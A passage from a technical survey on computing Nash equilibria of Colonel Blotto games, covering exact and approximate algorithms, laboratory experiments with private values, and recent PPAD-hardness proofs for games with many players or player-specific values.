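**Rounding.** In each round, the algorithm takes two battlefields and raises the probability of contesting one while lowering the probability of contesting the other, so that average spending stays the same. The round ends when one of the two probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The algorithm chooses which probability to raise at random, with odds that keep each one at 0.7 on average. After at most n − 1 rounds, no more than one battlefield is undecided. In one possible outcome, the player contests the first two battlefields for certain and the third with probability 0.75, and abandons the last two.

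**Grouping.** The algorithm then groups the battlefields that the player is certain to contest, as long as the highest bids in each group add up to no more than the budget. Each group gets one uniform bid, which the player divides in proportion to value. There are at most three groups, so with the undecided battlefield there are at most four bids to couple. In the example, the first two battlefields stay separate because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 0.7, which leaves three bids.

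**Coupling.** With three bids, the algorithm chooses one of a few line segments and then picks a uniformly random point on it. Every point on these segments is an allocation that spends exactly 0.7. The formulas in Bichler and Ghosh's proof give the following segments for the example.

| One end of the segment | Other end | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | 1/16 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 3/16 |
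| (0, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | 1/4 |
| (0, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 1/4 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 1/4 |

For instance, the bid on the first battlefield should be below 0.2 with probability 1/3. The third segment always gives such a bid and the fourth gives one a third of the time, so the probability is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The last segment leaves the third battlefield empty, which happens with probability 1/4, as required.

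Four bids are harder, and the algorithm has two methods for them. The first splits the bids into two pairs and adds a temporary bid to each pair, so that both sets of three have a constant total. The two temporary bids also have a constant total, so the algorithm can drop them and the original four still have a constant total. When this is impossible, the second method first determines whether the player contests the undecided battlefield and then adjusts the distributions of the other three bids to match. Bichler and Ghosh prove that one of the two methods always works.

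Perchet and colleagues had already reduced the problem to four bids, but they coupled these bids approximately. A table of joint probabilities for ten battlefields with 100 possible bids on each would have 10²⁰ entries. With four bids, the first three and the budget almost determine the fourth, so the table needs only about 3 million entries. Their algorithm starts with equal entries and repeatedly rescales them to match one marginal distribution at a time, a method called Sinkhorn scaling.

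Drawing from an ε-equilibrium in this way takes on the order of n² + log(1/ε)/ε⁴ operations. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the second term by about 15,000. Bichler and Ghosh's couplings are exact, so they avoid this term.

"Exact" here assumes an idealized computer that can store and draw real numbers with unlimited precision. A real computer can produce only finitely many digits, so it cannot sample exactly from a continuous distribution, and with equal budgets and three equal battlefields, every equilibrium strategy has continuous marginal distributions. Bichler and Ghosh also describe a version that uses ordinary random bits. Its running time grows polynomially in log(1/ε), so high accuracy requires little extra computation, and every allocation still spends exactly the budget.

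### An approximation scheme for all budgets and common values

When one battlefield is worth more than r/2, the General Lotto bids on it can exceed the weaker player's budget. An algorithm then has to find the marginal distributions and their coupling at the same time.

Bichler and Ghosh's second algorithm does this for any budgets and any common values. It is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which means it finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε and in the number of digits needed to write down the budgets, the values and ε.

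Because the game is constant-sum, the algorithm can compute each player's strategy separately. It looks for a strategy that minimizes the opponent's payoff from a best reply.

The first step is to show that a limited set of bids is enough. The proof takes any nearly optimal strategy, divides its bids on each battlefield into about 1/ε equally likely ranges, and lowers every bid to the bottom of its range. Every allocation still fits the player's budget, and an opponent's chance of winning with any given bid rises by at most about ε. This strategy isn't known in advance, but Bichler and Ghosh prove that fractions of limited length can replace its bids without changing what the opponent can win. The algorithm can therefore use a finite set of possible bids that depends only on the input.

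The second step avoids the problem with grids. Against a finite set of bids, the outcome depends only on which bids the opponent ties and which they beat. If the opponent picks one of these bids on each battlefield, they can tie all the chosen bids when the sum is at most their budget. When the sum is strictly less, they can beat any or all of them. In the grid example, 99 and 100 add up to 199, which is less than the budget of 200, so the algorithm includes the reply that beats both.

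The third step finds the strategy by simulated learning, similar to Beaglehole and colleagues' method. The algorithm adjusts the distribution of bids on each battlefield separately, ignoring the budget. In every round, it also selects a complete allocation within the budget, using penalties to push the selected allocations toward the same distributions. At the end, the player draws at random from the selected allocations and so never exceeds the budget.

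To save time, the algorithm first replaces the least valuable battlefields with about 1/ε representative ones, and later converts the bids back. Bichler and Ghosh report that they used ChatGPT to help improve the running time. On the idealized computer, and apart from logarithmic factors, computing the strategies takes a number of operations of order

n + k²/ε⁵,

where k is the smaller of n and 1/ε. For a fixed ε, the time is nearly proportional to the number of battlefields. But ten battlefields and an ε of 1% already give a bound of about 10¹² operations, before any constant factors. The result shows that the problem is tractable in principle more than it provides a practical tool.

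### What is still missing

We can now compute approximate equilibria for any two-player game with common values, although older papers describe the general problem as open. In 2016, Ahmadinejad and colleagues described the case of divisible budgets and unequal battlefields as open, and in 2022, Perchet and colleagues left out games with very unequal budgets or values. An ε-equilibrium also gives each player's equilibrium payoff to within ε, so we can calculate these payoffs as accurately as we like.

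With divisible budgets, exact equilibria are known if no battlefield is worth more than r/2, and in special cases outside that range, such as two battlefields or equally valuable ones. For the remaining games, there appears to be neither a formula for the equilibrium bids nor an efficient exact algorithm. An approximate solution does not give the formula, because strategies that are nearly impossible to exploit may still be quite different from an exact equilibrium.

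The table compares the algorithms for two players with common values. B is the larger number of units, k is the smaller of n and 1/ε, and the running times leave out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Method | Budgets and values | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | Whole units, any values | Exact | B¹²n⁴ |
| Linear program over flows | Whole units, any values | Exact | Polynomial in B and n, with about nB² constraints |
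| Learning by sampling | Whole units, payoffs in a fixed range | ε-equilibrium | n⁴(log B)⁴/ε⁶ |
| Sinkhorn scaling | Divisible, no value above r/2 | ε-equilibrium | n² + log(1/ε)/ε⁴ |
| Explicit coupling | Divisible, no value above r/2 | Exact | n |
| Approximation scheme | Divisible, any values | ε-equilibrium | n + k²/ε⁵ |

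## Computing equilibria with private or player-specific values

The algorithms for common values rely on the game being constant-sum, which means that minimizing the opponent's payoff also maximizes one's own. When values differ between players, these goals can conflict. Suppose one firm cares only about the northern market and its rival only about the southern one. To minimize the rival's payoff, the first firm would have to fight for the south, which is worth nothing to it. In equilibrium, each firm can put its whole budget on the market it wants and win it.

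### Easy to check, hard to find

We can still store a mixed strategy as a flow through a graph and find a best reply by dynamic programming. Bichler and Ghosh extend the payoff calculation to any number of players by going through the opponents one at a time and tracking how many tie. These methods make it easy to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium.

In a constant-sum game, a linear program can compute each player's strategy separately. In other games, we have to find the strategies together, because each one has to be a best reply to the others. This is harder because the equilibrium conditions multiply one player's unknown probabilities by another's, which makes them nonlinear. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even when all the values are whole numbers, so algorithms usually compute an ε-equilibrium instead.

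With private values, we need to compute a rule that gives every type an allocation. If there are six battlefields and ten possible values for each, there are a million types. If the battlefields are alike before the values are drawn, we can ignore the order of the values, which leaves 5,005 types. With 100 units to divide, dynamic programming finds one type's best reply in roughly 30,000 steps, so computing all 5,005 best replies to a given rule takes about 150 million steps. A computer can do this quickly, but finding a rule that is a best reply to itself is difficult because repeatedly replacing a rule with the best reply to it may never converge.

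### Three and six battlefields

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer computed equilibria for games with three and six battlefields. Each of the two players divides six votes among the battlefields, and each player's values are positive multiples of 50 euro cents that add up to 600 cents. All such lists of values are equally likely. There are 55 lists for three battlefields and 462 for six, or 12 and 11 if we ignore the order. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer chose these numbers partly so that a computer could solve the games, and they report one symmetric equilibrium for each. The equilibrium for three battlefields includes the following votes.

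| Values | Votes |
|---|---|
| 500, 50, 50 | 6, 0, 0 |
| 400, 150, 50 | 5, 1, 0 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 250, 200, 150 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 2, 2, 2 |

Players concentrate their votes more than they would if they split them in proportion to their values. With six votes and values of 400, 150 and 50, a proportional split would be 4, 1.5 and 0.5.

The chances of winning explain these choices. If a tie counts as half a win, a player in equilibrium wins a battlefield with the following probabilities.

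| Votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 17% | 44% | 58% | 69% | 78% | 87% | 96% |

The first vote on a battlefield adds 26 percentage points and the sixth adds only 9. If a player with values of 400, 150 and 50 moves the sixth vote from the first battlefield to the second, the player loses about 36 cents and gains about 40. A player with values of 500, 50 and 50 would lose 45 cents and gain 13, so that player keeps all six votes on the first battlefield. These comparisons apply to whole votes the earlier condition that the last bit of budget should yield the same amount, λ(v), on every battlefield.

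Repeated best replies can fail to settle on an equilibrium. For example, in the reported equilibrium, players with values of 300, 250 and 50 vote 3, 3 and 0. If they all do so, any one of them can gain about half a cent by voting 4, 2 and 0 instead. But if they all switch, 3, 3 and 0 becomes better by the same amount. The two choices are equally good only if these players use each half the time, so a player with private values may still have to randomize when bids come in whole units.

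In equilibrium with six battlefields, a player with values of 350, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 50 puts four votes on the most valuable battlefield and one vote on each of two others chosen at random. The opponent probably has a different favorite, so the player can win the most valuable battlefield without using all six votes.

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer tested these games and the two-battlefield game described earlier on 162 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Each group of 54 played one of the games for 50 rounds against randomly chosen opponents and was paid for three rounds picked at random. With two battlefields, most students learned the equilibrium strategy. With three, no more than 48% chose the equilibrium votes in any round, and with six, no more than 67% did.

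They still achieved most of the possible gains. The next table shows the gain over deciding each battlefield by coin toss, as a percentage of the largest possible gain for the values drawn in the experiment.

| Behavior | Two battlefields | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium votes | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Students' actual votes | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Each battlefield goes to the player who ranks it higher | 74% | 84% | 93% |
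| Random votes, but never fewer on a more valuable battlefield | 71% | 74% | 75% |

Random voting yields fairly high total payoffs as long as players never give a more valuable battlefield fewer votes than a less valuable one. Players made this mistake in only 4% of cases. High total payoffs are therefore weak evidence that people are playing the equilibrium.

When players know each other's values, some games have equilibria in fixed allocations. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer give an algorithm that finds one if it exists. Their later paper, *An Experiment on Non-Zero Sum Colonel Blotto Games* (2015), studies games with only one such equilibrium, in which a player may bid less on a battlefield they value more. Few subjects played the equilibrium at first, but many learned to, especially in games where equilibrium bids always rose with a player's values.

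### Divisible budgets and learning

When budgets are divisible, an algorithm can't list every allocation. *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games* (Ganzfried, 2020) adapts fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. Ganzfried's version stores each past allocation separately. After 1,000 rounds, the opponent's mixed strategy is 1,000 allocations with equal probability, so the algorithm doesn't have to represent a distribution over infinitely many allocations.

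Each best reply solves a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables record which of the opponent's past bids the new allocation beats. The program grows with every round, so later rounds take longer.

Ganzfried's test game has three battlefields worth 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which can appear in three equally likely orders. The weaker player has a budget of 7 and knows the order, while the stronger player has a budget of 10 and doesn't. After 5,000 rounds, which took 6.9 hours on a laptop, neither player could gain more than 0.031 by deviating. Ganzfried subtracts the value of lost battlefields from a player's payoff, so this error is about 1.5% of the total value. The stronger player's average payoff was −0.110, which corresponds to winning 44.5% of the value despite the larger budget. Another 5,000 rounds reduced the error to 0.021.

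This game is still constant-sum, because both players gain the same amount from winning a given battlefield. The algorithm can also run on games that are not constant-sum, but fictitious play may fail to converge in them. Private values on both sides would also make each round much slower, because each player would need a separate best reply for each of the 55 lists of values in the three-battlefield experiment.

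Neural networks can avoid storing a separate allocation for each type. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) trains networks that turn random numbers into allocations. Such a network can also take a player's budget or values as input, so one network can produce allocations for every type. The experiments include a game with two players, three battlefields and random budgets, but this does not test private values.

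In the fixed-budget version, networks given only one random number did not come close to equilibrium. The allocations in the t recipe lie on three line segments, so one random number is enough to choose among them. The cause must therefore be the training or the network's design.

The jumps in payoff at ties also cause problems for learning methods. *Finding Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Continuous Games through Deep Learning* (2019) reports that its method fails on ordinary Blotto payoffs, and tests the method on a version whose payoff changes smoothly with the difference between the bids.

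When players allocate whole units, Beaglehole and colleagues' fast learning method still runs with player-specific values, but it finds only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws an allocation for each player from a joint distribution, and no player can gain by committing in advance to a fixed allocation instead. The players' allocations may be correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they must be independent. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player's average play is also an approximate Nash equilibrium strategy, but this is not true in general.

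### What PPAD-hard means

Nash's theorem guarantees that a game with finitely many allocations has an equilibrium, so the question is how long it takes to find one. Computer scientists describe the difficulty of such problems with a class called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. The standard problem in this class involves a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. We are given the start of one path and must find the end of any path or another start. Following the given path always leads to an end, but the path may be exponentially long.

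Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to that class. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PPAD-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. These results concern the worst case, so many individual games may still be easy to solve.

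### Many players with three units each

In September 2026, Bichler and Ghosh proved that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-hard in Blotto games with many players, player-specific values and equal sharing of ties. This holds even if every player has exactly three units. A player with three units and ten battlefields has only 220 possible allocations, so the difficulty comes from how the players interact rather than from the number of allocations.

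The proof builds a Blotto game that simulates a logic circuit. Each variable in the circuit has its own player, who has three units and values two battlefields equally and far more than the rest. This player puts one unit on each of the two and adds the third to one of them, and that choice represents a 0 or a 1. Other players, most with only one unit, react by leaving a battlefield where they face two units and moving to others. Their moves change the best choice for the player who represents a gate's output. The circuit may contain loops, so we can't work through it from start to finish. Any sufficiently accurate equilibrium gives a consistent set of values for the whole circuit, and finding such a set is PPAD-hard.

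The accuracy at which computing an equilibrium is known to be hard depends on how we define an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the problem is hard for some constant ε if every allocation a player ever uses must be within ε of the best. An ordinary ε-equilibrium also allows much worse allocations, as long as players seldom use them. With many players, these rare mistakes can add up on a single battlefield, so Bichler and Ghosh prove hardness only when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Their main construction uses an error of 0.00001 for payoffs of up to 3, so the result does not rule out fast algorithms for rougher approximations.

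### Five players

Bichler and Ghosh asked whether the problem stays hard when the number of players is fixed. In *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (October 2026), Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved that it is PPAD-complete for five players, again with player-specific values and equal sharing of ties. Players in this construction may have many units, and the permitted error shrinks very quickly as the game grows.

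The proof embeds an arbitrary two-player game in a five-player Blotto game. Two of the players represent the row player and the column player. Each row and each column corresponds to a set of battlefields, and each row's set shares exactly one battlefield with each column's set. The players' values for that battlefield encode the payoffs for that combination of row and column. The other three players make it unprofitable for the first two to use allocations that don't correspond to a row or column.

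### Two battlefields with stepped payoffs

Pollatos and Kontogiannis also prove that two players and two battlefields are enough for PPAD-hardness if payoffs can rise in steps. A player's payoff on each battlefield then depends on the sizes of both bids, not only on which is higher. It never falls when the player bids more, never rises when the opponent bids more, and has at most four levels for any given opposing bid. As before, the permitted error shrinks as the game grows.

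The proof starts with a two-player game in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column of either player's payoff table contains at most three 1s. Finding a sufficiently accurate equilibrium of such games is known to be PPAD-hard.

Suppose each player has four actions, numbered 0 to 3. In the Blotto game, each player has three units to divide between two battlefields. Bidding i on the first leaves 3 − i for the second, so each allocation corresponds to exactly one action.

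The remaining task is to reproduce the original payoffs. Suppose the first player's four actions give payoffs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 against some action by the opponent. These payoffs go up and down, while a battlefield's payoff can only rise with the player's bid there. However, we can split the original payoffs into a part that only rises and a part that only falls.

| Bid on the first battlefield | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
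|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Part paid by the first battlefield | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Part paid by the second battlefield | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first part goes up by 1 whenever the original payoff rises from 0 to 1, and the second goes down by 1 whenever the original payoff falls back to 0. A larger bid on the first battlefield means a smaller bid on the second, so the second part rises with the player's bid on the second battlefield. Because the original payoff has at most three 1s, neither part can have more than four levels.

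The payoffs must also be nonnegative and must not rise with the opponent's bid. If the opponent bids j on the first battlefield, we add 3(3 − j) to the payoff there and 3j + 3 to the payoff on the second. Each addition falls by 3 for every extra unit the opponent bids on that battlefield, which is enough to outweigh any change in the original parts. The two additions always total 12, so every payoff in the Blotto game is the original payoff plus 12.

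Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change what that player gains by switching actions. After we do this for both players, the Blotto game has the same equilibria as the original game, so a fast algorithm for this kind of Blotto game would also solve the original.

This result does not apply to winner-takes-all payoffs, for which the two-battlefield game has a known solution. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove hardness for games with more battlefields and simpler payoffs based on a single threshold c. A player who bids at least c on a battlefield receives a fixed amount, plus a bonus if the opponent bids less than c. These payoffs still differ from winner-takes-all, where the bid needed to win depends on the opponent's bid.

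### Cases that are still easy

If every player has a single unit and tied players share equally, each player simply chooses a battlefield, which becomes less attractive as more players choose it. Such games always have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, and known algorithms find one in polynomial time. Bichler and Ghosh leave open the case of two units per player. They also prove that if ties can favor some players over others, computing an equilibrium is hard even when each player has one unit and all players have identical values.

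Pollatos and Kontogiannis show that the game becomes easy to solve if all players who tie for the highest bid receive the battlefield's full value. Suppose three players have 6, 4 and 3 units, there are four battlefields, and nobody receives anything from a battlefield without bids. The richest player bids 3, 1, 1 and 1. Each of the others then matches the bids on the most valuable set of battlefields they can. The player with 4 units, for example, can match the bid on the first battlefield and one other, or match all three of the smaller bids. The richest player loses nothing when others match these bids, so no one has a reason to change. If tied players split the value instead, each match reduces the richest player's payoff, and the argument fails.

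**Low-rank payoffs.** Pollatos and Kontogiannis classify two-player games by how the sum of the players' payoffs depends on their allocations. If the sum is constant, or is a function of one player's allocation plus a function of the other's, the game has rank 0 and is as easy to solve as a constant-sum game. In general, the rank is the number of extra terms needed to describe the sum, each the product of a function of one player's allocation and a function of the other's. For any fixed rank, their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of battlefields, the number of units and 1/ε.

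This result offers little help with ordinary player-specific values. If two players have B units each and disagree about the value of even one battlefield, the rank is already B, or B − 1 if B is odd, so it grows with the budgets instead of staying fixed.

### What this means for private values

A game with known player-specific values is a private-value game in which each player has only one possible type. An algorithm that could handle any number of players and any distribution of types for each player would therefore also solve the games that Bichler and Ghosh and Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved hard. So the general private-value problem with whole units and equal sharing of ties is also PPAD-hard, even with five players.

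These results do not establish hardness for the symmetric case, where all players draw their values from the same distribution. The hardness proofs need players in different roles to have different values, but with only one possible type, all players would have the same values. We could try to make each role a type and have players draw their roles at random, but then several players might draw the same role and other roles might go unfilled. A proof would have to handle these cases, and none appears to have been published.

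The two-player game with player-specific values, whole units and ordinary winner-takes-all payoffs is also unresolved. Pollatos and Kontogiannis listed it as an open problem in October 2026. A hardness proof for this game would also apply to two-player games with private values, but a fast algorithm might not, because it would need to handle only one type per player.

Special cases can also have simple solutions even if the general problem is hard. Examples are the formula for values on a sphere and the continuum rule for hundreds of similar battlefields. The cases with neither a formula nor a good approximation are mainly those with a few battlefields and an arbitrary distribution of values. Small examples, such as the experimental games with six votes, can still be solved numerically.
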